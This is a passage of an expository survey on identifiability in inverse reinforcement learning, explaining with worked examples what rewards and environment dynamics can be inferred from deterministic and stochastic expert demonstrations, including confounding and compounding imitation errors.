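# Identifiability of rewards and world models from expert demonstrations

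## What does it mean to identify a reward or a world model from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from a record of what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives each situation and action a number, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts from the behaviour of an agent, the "expert", and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Engineers use it when nobody can write the reward down by hand. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest published application they know of is a 360-million-parameter model of drivers' route preferences. Barnes and colleagues fitted it in 2024 to 110 million Google Maps trips, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

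Demonstrations also show what followed each action, so a learner can try to infer a world model, meaning a description of what each action would lead to, as well as a reward. Either inference can fail however much data the learner has. For example, if two different rewards would make the expert act in exactly the same way, the learner cannot tell which one the expert has. Identifiability theory is the study of which unknowns can be determined from a given kind of data.

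### States, actions and values

Nearly all of this theory uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities (or "dynamics") $T(s'|s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It also has a reward $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Some authors let the reward also depend on the next state, but within one fixed environment this adds nothing, because averaging over next states gives an equivalent $R(s,a)$.

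Take a house with two rooms. The states are room 1 and room 2, the actions are "stay" and "switch", and moves always succeed, so $T(1|2,\text{switch}) = 1$. The discount factor is 0.5, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.5 if it arrives one step later and 0.25 if two steps later.

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if, in every state, some action has probability 1, and stochastic otherwise. Two experts live in the house at different times. The deterministic expert switches out of room 2 and then stays in room 1 forever. The stochastic expert stays with probability 0.8 when in room 1 and with probability 0.5 when in room 2, so it keeps moving between the rooms and spends five-sevenths of its time in room 1 in the long run.

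The value function $V(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onward, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity after taking action $a$ first. For an expert that always picks the best action, the two fit together as follows:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a).$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, this equation has exactly one solution.

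Suppose each step in room 1 gives a reward of 1 and each step in room 2 gives nothing. Staying in room 1 forever is worth $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$, so $V(1) = 2$. From room 2 the best plan is to switch, which gives nothing now and a value of 2 one step later, discounted by half, so $V(2) = 1$. Staying one more step in room 2 would give $Q(2,\text{stay}) = 0.5$, and leaving room 1 would give $Q(1,\text{switch}) = 1.5$. Each is worse than the best action in the same room, so the deterministic expert's behaviour is optimal for this reward. Under the same reward, the stochastic expert's policy is worth only about 1.76 from room 1 and 0.59 from room 2.

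That gap needs explaining, because an agent that simply maximises expected reward never gains by randomising. Machine learning researchers usually assume that the expert values some randomness (entropy) in its own choices. In dynamic discrete choice, an econometric model, the expert instead has randomly changing preferences that an observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust show that, under standard assumptions, both accounts yield the same formula: the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$, where $Q$ now includes the effect of the randomness and $\lambda$ sets how noisy the choices are.

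### What a demonstration contains

A demonstration is a sequence of states and actions. For example, one run of the deterministic expert is "room 2, switch, room 1, stay, room 1, stay", and so on. Each step shows the current state, the expert's action and the next state, but not the reward. The learner has to infer any difference in reward between the two rooms from the expert's choices.

Policies and dynamics are easier to identify because the learner can estimate them by counting. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, estimate $\pi(a|s)$ by the fraction of visits to $s$ on which the expert took $a$, and $T(s'|s,a)$ by the fraction of those occasions on which $s'$ followed. The first estimate converges to the true value if state $s$ keeps recurring in the data. The second needs the pair $(s,a)$ to keep recurring, which is a stronger condition.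 For example, the deterministic expert never stays in room 2, so the learner can't estimate the effect of staying there by counting.

### Identifiability and shortage of data

After 100 visits to room 1, the learner's estimate of the stochastic expert's 0.8 probability has a standard error of 0.04, which falls to 0.004 after 10,000 visits. More visits shrink this statistical uncertainty toward zero. Identifiability concerns the uncertainty that remains however much data the learner has. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the term in 1949, distinguished the variability of finite samples from the limits on inference "even from an infinite number of observations".

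Let $\theta$ stand for everything unknown, and let $P_\theta$ be the probability distribution the data would have if $\theta$ were the truth. In the standard definition, which is the starting point of *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020), $\theta$ is identifiable if the map from $\theta$ to $P_\theta$ is one-to-one, meaning that different values of $\theta$ always produce different distributions. Two values that produce the same distribution are "observationally equivalent" and cannot be distinguished even with unlimited data.

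In IRL, the unknowns are the discount factor, the reward and the dynamics, and Rawat and Rust ask whether the map from these to the policy has an inverse. In general it does not, as one would expect from counting parameters. The two-room house has nine unknown numbers: one discount factor, four rewards (one for each pair of room and action) and four free transition probabilities. The stochastic expert's policy consists of only two numbers, 0.8 and 0.5. Recording the next states can identify the dynamics, but that still leaves five unknowns to infer from the two policy numbers. The mismatch is greater for a deterministic expert, because the house allows only four deterministic policies, which infinitely many rewards must share.

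An unknown is partially identifiable if the data rule out some of its possible values but leave more than one. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of identification in econometrics, gives the example of a researcher who knows what share of their budgets households spend on food and wants to know the share they spend on clothing. If food takes 30% on average, clothing takes between 0 and 70%. A larger sample would make the estimate for food more precise, but it would not narrow the range for clothing.

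Assumptions can shrink the set of candidates that fit the data, so every identifiability result is conditional on them. If we know only that a number's square is 4, the number could be 2 or −2, but if we also know that it isn't negative, it must be 2. Lewbel points out that identification always requires a model of some kind, even in a purely experimental setting. In IRL, identification depends heavily on the behavioural model, the assumed rule that turns a reward into a policy. Calling a reward identifiable therefore always means that it is identifiable if the expert chooses in the way we assume.

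Researchers disagree about what to do when the data leave a set of possible answers. A common response in reward learning has been to add constraints until only one reward remains. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prefer to describe the whole set and then ask whether the intended use can tolerate the ambiguity. If every reward in the set leads to the same decision, the ambiguity is harmless for that decision. Lewbel reports a middle course from econometrics, which is to find the assumptions that would give a single answer, drop the least defensible, and see how much the set grows. The last two approaches let a reader see how much of the answer came from the data and how much from the assumptions.

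### Two meanings of "world model"

"World model" can mean either the environment's true dynamics, which are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, or the expert's beliefs about those probabilities. The next states recorded in the demonstrations are evidence about the true dynamics, but the expert's choices depend on its beliefs.

In the two-room house, the record shows that switching out of room 2 always works. The deterministic expert might still believe that the door jams half the time. If it wants to be in room 1, it will switch anyway, because an attempt that might fail is better than no attempt, so it will behave the same way as an expert with accurate beliefs.

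Most of the literature closes this gap by assuming that agents' beliefs about the transitions match the actual probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust describe this assumption as strong, but it is convenient because the learner can then estimate the dynamics from the data and treat the result as the expert's own view. When the reward is known, the learner can sometimes infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, whose reward is hardly in doubt (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it). By fixing this reward and restricting the form that beliefs can take, the researchers could recover what servers believed about how serve direction affects their chance of winning. The problem is harder when the reward and beliefs are both unknown.

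### What would happen and what would have happened

Even perfect knowledge of the true dynamics leaves some questions about actions unanswered. An interventional question asks what would happen, on average, if the agent took a given action in a given state. An individual counterfactual asks what would have happened on one particular occasion had the agent acted differently. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) explains the difference with a structural causal model, which writes the next state as a fixed function of the current state, the action and a hidden noise term. The answers to interventional questions are the transition probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$. Answering an individual counterfactual requires inferring which noise values are consistent with what was observed on that occasion, then replaying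 the step with the other action and the same noise.

Many causal models share the same transition probabilities. Suppose the door between the rooms became unreliable, and an expert could either push it or slide it, each of which works half the time. The expert pushes and the door stays shut. If a single bolt blocks both movements, sliding would have failed too. If the mechanism always blocks exactly one of them, sliding would have worked. If the two fail independently, sliding would have had a one-half chance of working. Even an endless log of pushes and slides would look the same in all three cases, because the expert never gets to try both on the same occasion.

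Lally and colleagues call this causal uncertainty, as opposed to the statistical uncertainty that comes from estimating $T$ with limited data. They note that without further assumptions, the bounds on a counterfactual probability tend to be loose and may run from 0 to 1. Causal uncertainty matters for explaining a failure after the event. Their example is a model of sepsis treatment, used to ask whether a different dose at one step would have spared a patient an adverse outcome. It matters much less for planning, since the Bellman equation uses only the transition probabilities. In the original house, where moves always succeed, there is no noise to carry over, so the two kinds of question have the same answer.

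### Why a copy of the behaviour is not enough

If the goal is only to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same environment, a learner doesn't need to infer the reward. It can estimate the policy by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state, and then follow that policy. This is imitation learning, and it may be enough for a robot that will repeat one task in one factory.

Suppose the two actions in the two-room house swap effects, so that "stay" moves the agent to the other room and "switch" leaves it where it is. A copy of the deterministic expert starts in room 1 and chooses "stay", which moves it to room 2. There it chooses "switch", as the expert always did, and remains in room 2 forever. A learner that had inferred a reward of 1 for being in room 1 would recompute the best policy and reverse both actions. But the original demonstrations fit another reward equally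 well, one that gives 1 for choosing "stay" in room 1 and "switch" in room 2, wherever those actions lead. A learner that had inferred this reward would predict no change in the expert's behaviour.

Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument against using patterns in past behaviour to forecast the effects of a new government policy. People's decision rules are their best responses to the conditions they face, so when the conditions change, the rules change and the fitted patterns break down. Cao and colleagues conclude that finding a reward that reproduces the expert's observed policy is not enough for IRL, because valid predictions in a changed environment may require the specific reward that the expert faces.

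Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been one of the highest in the world and has varied so little that past data offer hardly any evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then computed how the same people would behave under other rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The accuracy of such forecasts depends on the accuracy of the inferred preferences. Rawat and Rust add that where past policy has varied enough, simpler models that only summarise behaviour can predict some effects of a change without inferring preferences.

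### Origins

The problem has several precursors. Economists were the first to encounter identifiability, when studying markets. Lewbel traces the textbook case to Philip Wright, who pointed out in 1915 that what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was actually a supply curve, revealed by shifts in demand. In the 1940s, Koopmans and others at the Cowles Foundation developed a general theory of such problems.

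In 1964 the control engineer Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find all the cost functions for which a given rule for steering a system is optimal. He fully analysed the case of linear systems with quadratic costs and a single control input. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s, and Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of the demand for labour introduced choices made over time. In 1987 John Rust extended an earlier model of one-off choices to sequences of choices, creating the dynamic discrete choice framework.

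Stuart Russell introduced the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour to machine learning in 1998. His formulation assumed that measurements of an agent's behaviour and sensory inputs were given, along with a model of its physical environment, so only the reward was unknown. Russell noted that the problem was ill-posed. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with any expert's behaviour. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Russell characterised the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They identified the size of that set, which they called degeneracy, as a key issue. To choose among these rewards, they proposed a heuristic that prefers one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

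## What does a deterministic expert reveal about the environment?

A deterministic expert's demonstrations show where one action leads in each visited state and give no direct evidence about the other actions. In the two-room house, the expert leaves room 2 and then stays in room 1, so even unlimited demonstrations don't show what would happen if it chose to stay in room 2 or leave room 1. A learner can sometimes infer some of this missing information by assuming that the expert chose well, but only if the learner also knows something about what the expert wants.

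### Why untried actions drop out of the data

Write $\mu(s_0)$ for the chance that a run starts in state $s_0$. The probability of a demonstration with $H$ steps is

$$P(s_0,a_0,s_1,\dots,s_H) = \mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\pi(a_t|s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

The transition row $T(\cdot|s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state after action $a$ in state $s$. If the expert never takes $a$ in $s$, then $\pi(a|s)=0$ and the row does not appear in the probability of any demonstration that can occur. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on the row, and more data cannot help identify it.

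The same is true of every row for a state the expert never reaches. Suppose two environments agree on all the state-action pairs the expert visits and give the same distribution over the first $t$ steps. The expert follows the same policy in both, so its next action has the same distribution, and so does the next state, because the environments agree on that pair. By induction, the two environments give the same distribution over data of every length. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) state in *Offline Inverse RL* that, even with infinite data, the learner can identify the dynamics only up to the equivalence class of models that agree on the visited pairs.

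An environment with $n$ states and $k$ actions has $n \times k$ transition rows. A deterministic policy that doesn't change over time uses one row per state, so the data identify at most $n$ rows and leave at least $n(k-1)$ undetermined. On a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, the data identify at most 25 of the 100 rows, and fewer if the expert never visits some squares. The two-room house has four rows. Runs that start in room 2 reveal two of them, and runs that start in room 1 reveal only one.

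Suppose switching out of room 1 leads either to room 2 or into a pit with no way out. A house with the pit and a house without it produce the same demonstrations. The difference doesn't affect a learner that only has to copy the expert, but it is important for one that has to plan a trip from room 1 to room 2, because the demonstrations contain no evidence about whether the trip is safe.

This count treats every row as a separate unknown. If we knew that "switch" used the same door mechanism in both rooms, we could infer what it does in room 1 from its success in room 2. The count also assumes that the record includes the actions. In *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning*, Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl (2016) worked with recordings of states alone. They take the dynamics as given because, as they point out, a learner that sees no actions and is free to adjust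 the dynamics could explain any observed transition.

### What the expert's optimality adds

The proof above holds the policy fixed while the environment changes. But an expert that plans would act differently in some environments, so the fact that it leaves an action untried can be evidence about that action. If the expert's policy is optimal and $V$ is its value function, then for every visited state $s$ and every untaken action $a$,

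$$R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V(s') \le V(s).$$

A learner that knows the reward and the discount factor can compute $V$ for the visited states from the transition rows it has identified, because $V$ depends only on the actions the expert takes. If an untried action can lead only to visited states, its transition row is the only unknown left in the inequality.

For example, let each step in room 1 pay 1 and switching in room 2 pay 0, as before, but let staying in room 2 pay 0.25. The expert's values are still $V(1)=2$ and $V(2)=1$. Suppose the untried "stay" leads to room 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise back to room 2. Its value is

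$$Q(2,\text{stay}) = 0.25 + 0.5\,[\,2p + (1-p)\,] = 0.75 + 0.5p.$$

Switching is worth 1, so it is optimal only if $0.75+0.5p \le 1$, which gives $p \le 0.5$. If staying led to room 1 more than half the time, the expert would do better to stay and collect the 0.25.

How much the learner can infer from the expert's choice depends on the reward. If the reward for staying in room 2 were 0, the condition would be $0.5+0.5p \le 1$, which holds for every $p$, so the learner would learn nothing about $p$. If the reward were 0.5, only $p=0$ would satisfy the condition. An untried action with a high immediate reward must have poor later consequences, since the expert would otherwise have taken it, but an untried action with a low immediate reward could lead to almost any state.

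The inequality also limits only how good an untried action can be. Suppose staying in room 2 drops the agent into the pit, which is worth 0, with probability $q$. The condition becomes $p - q \le 0.5$, so $p$ could be as high as 0.75 if the other 0.25 went to the pit. The bound of 0.5 therefore relied on knowing that only the two rooms were possible outcomes. Optimality also doesn't determine whether there is a pit behind the door of room 1. Switching there is worth 1.5 if it leads to room 2 and 1 if it leads to the pit, and both are less than the 2 the expert gets by staying. Each untried action adds one inequality, but its row has $n-1$ free numbers, so the learner usually ends up with a range of possible rows.

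If the reward $r$ for staying in room 2 is unknown, the bound on $p$ disappears. The condition becomes $r \le 0.5 - 0.5p$, and for any $p$ some $r$ satisfies it. More generally, the expert's optimality excludes no environment if nothing is known about the reward. Lazzati and colleagues note that a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others makes the expert optimal wherever the untried actions lead.

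The missing rows also limit what the learner can be sure of about the reward. Lazzati and colleagues consider rewards that make the expert optimal in every environment that fits the data. They prove that when the data come only from a deterministic expert, any such reward must be at least as high for the expert's action as for any other action in the same state. An untried action might have the same consequences as the expert's, and then only the immediate reward could justify the expert's choice. The reward in the example doesn't meet this condition, because it is 0.25 for staying in room 2 and 0 for switching, even though the expert is optimal for it whenever $p \le 0.5$. The learner therefore can't safely infer that the expert gave up 0.25 now to get more later.

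The bound also assumes that the expert knows the dynamics. Suppose $p$ is really 0.9, which makes staying worth 1.2, but the expert believes $p$ is 0.1. The expert then values staying at 0.8 and switches, and because it never stays, it never discovers its mistake. The bound $p \le 0.5$ therefore describes the expert's belief, and it applies to the environment only if that belief is accurate.

### Turning optimality into an estimator

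Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, use such inequalities to estimate the true dynamics from demonstrations when the reward is known. They argue that this is reasonable in medicine, where it is easier to say which outcomes are good than to predict how a body will respond to treatment. Their expert may take any action whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in that state. The method treats the actions in the data as acceptable and the rest as inferior. In each state, it then requires the estimated dynamics to make every observed action better than every unobserved one by at least $\varepsilon$, and to keep the values of the observed actions within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

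The algorithm first estimates the dynamics by counting observed transitions, giving every next state an equal chance if an action is untried. It then looks for the dynamics closest to this estimate, in squared error, that satisfy the inequalities. Because the values in the inequalities depend on the dynamics, the algorithm holds the values fixed, solves the resulting quadratic program, recomputes the values and repeats until the inequalities hold. This produces a single estimate, but many other dynamics would also satisfy the inequalities. A Bayesian version draws a sample of them, and the spread of the sample indicates how uncertain the learner should be.

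Benac and colleagues compared both versions with an older method by Herman and colleagues (2016), which fits the dynamics assuming that the expert is soft-optimal. The tests used a 25-square grid, where moves slip 20% of the time, and ten randomly generated environments with 15 states and five actions each. The simulated expert used more than one action in about 40% of states, so it was only partly deterministic. For each method, they planned with the estimated dynamics and measured how often the resulting policy chose a near-optimal action under the true dynamics. They then repeated the planning with a changed reward.

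| Share of states with a near-optimal action | Grid, original reward | Grid, changed reward | Random, original reward | Random, changed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting alone | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Soft-optimal method | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Inequalities, single estimate | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Inequalities, Bayesian | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Under the original reward, the inequalities help a lot compared with counting. Under the changed reward, the results are mixed. In the random environments, where the new reward reverses which states are desirable, the single estimate is only slightly better than counting and the Bayesian version is worse. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because the inequalities restrict how much the untried actions are worth under the old reward, and the new reward values the same consequences differently. The single estimate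 was only about 3% closer to the true dynamics than counting on the grid, and 8% closer in the random environments, so most of the improvement in decisions came without recovering the missing rows.

Another test used hospital records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. The single estimate led to an acceptable treatment in all states, while counting did so in 52% of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the inequalities force the estimated dynamics to favour the treatments that clinicians actually gave, and nobody knows the true dynamics of these patients. In a further test on the grid, a version that learned the reward and the dynamics together did almost as well as the version with the known reward. However, its prior already put a reward of 10 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so it started with most of the relevant information about the reward.

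### When small errors lead outside the data

In a finite environment like the house, a learner with enough data can copy the expert exactly, and an exact copy visits only the states that the expert visited. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles or motor torques, the copy is always slightly off. Its errors lead to states that the expert never visited, where the learner has no data on what the expert would do or how the system would respond. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the resulting loss in performance can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

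Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that the data cannot tell apart. The state has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $u_1$ is the part of the action that acts on $x_1$. For one setting of their parameter, the next value of $x_1$ and the experts' actions are:

| | Next value of $x_1$ | Expert's action $u_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | $1.4x_1 + 0.6x_2 + u_1$ | $-1.4x_1 - 0.6x_2$ |
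| System 2 | $-0.9x_1 + 0.6x_2 + u_1$ | $0.9x_1 - 0.6x_2$ |

Each expert brings $x_1$ to zero in one step, while $x_2$ shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step. If the demonstrations start with $x_1=0$, $x_1$ stays at zero, both experts play $u_1=-0.6x_2$, and the two systems produce the same trajectories. These demonstrations don't show how to respond when $x_1$ is not zero.

An imitator that matches the data will play $-0.6x_2$ plus some response $a x_1$ of its own. An error in $x_1$ is then multiplied at each step by $1.4+a$ in system 1 and by $a-0.9$ in system 2. The error dies out in system 1 only if $a$ is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in system 2 only if $a$ is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of $a$ makes it die out in both. The best compromise, $a=-0.25$, makes the error grow by 15% per step in either system, or more than a thousandfold over 50 steps.

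Both systems are stable without control, so any disturbance would fade if the agent did nothing. In system 1, this happens because $x_2$ counteracts the growth of $x_1$. The expert's visible action, $-0.6x_2$, cancels that effect, and the expert compensates with a response to $x_1$ that never appears in the data. The imitator copies the cancellation but has to guess the response to $x_1$.

The process starts only if there is a small error in $x_1$. The full construction produces one by adding starting states in which the expert's action is a complicated function of the state, which a finite number of demonstrations can only approximate. Let $\epsilon_n$ be the error a good algorithm makes on the expert's own states after $n$ demonstrations. By the theorem, for every learning algorithm of a certain kind, the family contains a system on which the algorithm's error in execution is at least proportional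 to $1.05^H\epsilon_n$, up to a ceiling, where $H$ is the number of steps. More demonstrations reduce $\epsilon_n$, but the multiplier $1.05^H$ doubles about every 14 steps.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The learner doesn't know the dynamics and can't interact with the system or the expert. If it knew the dynamics, it could consider only policies that keep the system stable.
- The learned policy varies smoothly with the state, depends only on the current state, and adds at most a kind of noise that is the same in every state.
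- The expert's trajectories cover too little of the state space. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that simple copying avoids the exponential growth when the expert's states are spread widely enough.

The result holds whether the learner copies actions directly or infers a reward first, and even if it knows the cost function. But this is a worst-case result, so it shows that some systems are hard, not that typical robot tasks are.

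Some common practices in robotics avoid the theorem's conclusion by violating its conditions. One is action chunking, in which a policy executes several actions before observing the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential growth if the system is stable on its own. For systems that need control to remain stable, Simchowitz and colleagues show that no algorithm can always avoid exponential growth using the expert's trajectories alone, at least when the state has enough dimensions. The data must then be collected differently, for instance with noise added to the expert's actions.

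### Separating an action's effect from the state's own evolution

The same problem affects world models that learn from video or sensor readings. Many of these use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and learns to predict the next list from the current one and the action. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, ask when this training recovers the true dynamics. They assume a hidden state $z$ that evolves as

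$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + \text{noise},$$

where $A$ describes how the state changes by itself and $B$ describes the effect of the action. If the expert always plays $a_t = K z_t$, the equation becomes $z_{t+1} = (A+BK)z_t + \text{noise}$, and the data identify only the combination $A+BK$.

For a one-dimensional example, let $K=-0.4$ and suppose the data show that $A+BK=0.5$. The models $A=0.9$, $B=1$ and $A=0.1$, $B=-1$ both satisfy this equation, so they predict the expert's trajectories equally well, even though the same action pushes the state up in one and down in the other.

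Identifying the environment depends on how much the expert's action still varies once the state is fixed. Zhang and colleagues measure this by $\rho$, the variance of the action given the state in whichever direction it varies least. If $\rho$ is above zero, and the hidden state meets a separate condition on how predictable it is, the best-fitting model recovers the state, $A$ and $B$, up to a rotation or reflection of the coordinates. A small $\rho$ is enough in theory but unreliable in practice, because for any $\delta>0$, some model has an excess error of $\delta$ on the expert's data and $\delta/\rho$ on a wider range of actions. If the expert's actions include noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, then $\rho=0.01$ and that model's error is a hundred times larger on the wider range. Zhang and colleagues call this counterfactual error, but it concerns average outcomes, so it is interventional.

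Their simulations show the same pattern. They trained models on 100,000 transitions from a two-dimensional system, with six levels of noise in the actions and four ways of distorting the state into observations. Without noise, the models predicted the results of the expert's actions accurately and those of other actions badly. A planner using these models often ended up far from its target, but its error fell sharply as the noise increased.

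The linear equation is a strong assumption because it connects what happens in different states. It would even let a learner identify $A$ and $B$ separately from some deterministic experts, such as one that played $a=z^3$, because $z$ and $z^3$ are not proportional. Without linearity, the learner would again see the result of only one action in each state.

Goal-directed behaviour can also make it harder to recover the state itself. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) found that the state of the Reacher system could be recovered from data that varied evenly in all directions, but not from the data of a goal-directed policy, which stayed in a small region. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) proves a related result for JEPA models, which also requires the actions to cause enough variation in how the state changes. It adds that this condition is hard to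 verify in real applications because nobody observes the hidden state directly.

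## What does a stochastic expert reveal about the environment?

A stochastic expert can show where every action leads, provided that it tries every action in every state and its choices vary for reasons unrelated to what happens next. In the two-room house, it spends four-sevenths of its steps staying in room 1 and one-seventh each on leaving room 1, staying in room 2 and leaving room 2. A record of 7,000 steps therefore holds about 1,000 examples of each of the three rarer moves. The learner can fill in all four transition rows, whereas the deterministic expert revealed at most two.

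### Coverage

Coverage is the condition that every action of interest has a positive probability in every state of interest. It lets the learner apply the counting estimate to every transition row. After $N$ steps, that estimate is

$$\hat T_N(s'|s,a) = \frac{\#\{t \le N : s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ s_{t+1} = s'\}}{\#\{t \le N : s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}}.$$

Convergence requires each pair $(s,a)$ to keep recurring. A soft-optimal expert gives every action a positive probability, so this happens as long as the expert keeps returning to $s$. To guarantee these returns, Cao and colleagues add an accessibility condition, which requires that from any state, some finite sequence of actions has a positive chance of reaching any other state.

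The house meets this condition, but a house with an inescapable pit behind the door of room 1 would not. In one endless run, the learner would see the fall once and then only the pit, so it would need many separate runs, each starting in one of the rooms.

### The cost of rare actions

If an expert takes an action in a state with probability $p$, the chance that the action never appears in $n$ visits to that state is $(1-p)^n$. This drops below 5% after about $3/p$ visits. For a soft-optimal expert with two actions, the worse one has probability $1/(1+e^{\Delta/\lambda})$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their values and $\lambda$ is the noise level. The number of visits needed to see the worse action therefore grows exponentially with the gap.

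| Value gap, in units of λ | Probability of the worse action | Visits for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | about 450 |
| 6.9 | 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | about 66,000 |

One example isn't enough to estimate a probability. If an action works about half the time, the learner needs 100 examples to get a standard error of 0.05, which takes about 100,000 visits when the expert chooses that action with probability $p = 0.001$. The demonstrations contain the fewest examples of the actions the expert considers worst, which are often the ones a planner most needs to know about.

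With a counting estimator, the learner can see which rows are empty, but a neural network makes predictions for them anyway. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) compares two models of Four Rooms, a small navigation task, both trained on expert data from the same source. It reports that the model trained on 150 trajectories predicted the expert's usual move whichever action it was given, while the model trained on 300,000 responded to actions almost perfectly. The expert did sometimes take the rare actions, but the smaller dataset held too few examples of them.

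### When hidden information drives the choice

Counting measures how often $s'$ followed when the expert chose $a$. To read this as the effect of $a$, we need those occasions to be a fair sample of all the expert's visits to that state. They are if the expert flips a coin, breaks ties at random or has passing moods that don't affect the outcome, but they may not be if the expert responds to something the learner cannot see.

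Suppose half of a doctor's patients are severe cases and half are mild. The doctor treats all the severe cases and none of the mild ones, but the records omit severity. In the records, 60% of treated patients recover, compared with 90% of untreated patients, so treatment looks harmful. But if only 10% of severe patients would recover without treatment, then treatment raises their recovery rate from 10% to 60%, and leaving everyone untreated would give an overall recovery rate of 50%, not 90%.

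The doctor treats every severe patient and no mild ones, so the policy is deterministic given what the doctor sees. It looks random in the record, with half of all patients treated, because the record merges the two states. The merged record seems to cover both actions, but it contains no evidence about untreated severe patients or treated mild ones, just as the deterministic expert's record contained none about staying in room 2.

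Severity is a hidden confounder, meaning an unrecorded variable that affects both the action and what follows. It would do no damage if the doctor couldn't see it either. A doctor who treated patients at random would leave severe and mild cases untreated in equal numbers, and counting would give the correct 50%. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, separate these two situations with the condition

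$$S_{t+1}(a) \perp A_t \mid H_t.$$

Here $S_{t+1}(a)$ is the state that would follow if the expert took action $a$, and $H_t$ is the recorded history. The condition means that, given the history, the expert's choice carries no further information about what each action would lead to. If it holds and the expert sometimes takes $a$, we can recover the effect of $a$ by counting the states that follow it.

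The demonstrations cannot show whether the condition holds, because the doctor's records would look the same even if 95% of severe patients would recover untreated. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) constructs a family of two-action environments in which any learner limited to demonstrations does worse than the best policy in at least one environment, even with unlimited data. One informative experiment is enough to remove this shortfall.

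Without an experiment, the learner can still put bounds on the effect. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, adapt a standard argument from causal inference. Let $\tilde T$ be the frequency obtained by counting. On the occasions when the expert chose $a$, we know how often $s'$ followed. On the others, $a$ might have led to $s'$ every time or never. This gives

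$$\tilde T(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a|s) \;\le\; T(s'|s,a) \;\le\; \tilde T(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a|s) + 1 - \pi(a|s).$$

For the untreated patients, the bounds are $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ and $0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95$, and the true value of 0.5 lies between them. The width of the interval is the probability that the expert takes a different action, so for an action with probability 0.001, the interval covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

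Dynamic discrete choice models exclude the problem by assumption. Let $\varepsilon$ be the expert's private preference shock in state $s$. Rust's 1987 framework assumes conditional independence:

$$\Pr(s',\varepsilon' \mid s,\varepsilon,a) = T(s'|s,a)\,g(\varepsilon'|s').$$

The shock can affect the next state only through the action, and the next shock depends only on the next recorded state. A full waiting room could be such a shock if it made the doctor less likely to treat but did not otherwise affect recovery. Severity would violate the first condition because it affects recovery directly.

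### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Hidden information causes another problem when a model trained on the expert's record chooses actions itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A sequence model trained on the expert's record learns to predict a prize whichever box the expert opens, and this prediction is correct for the expert.

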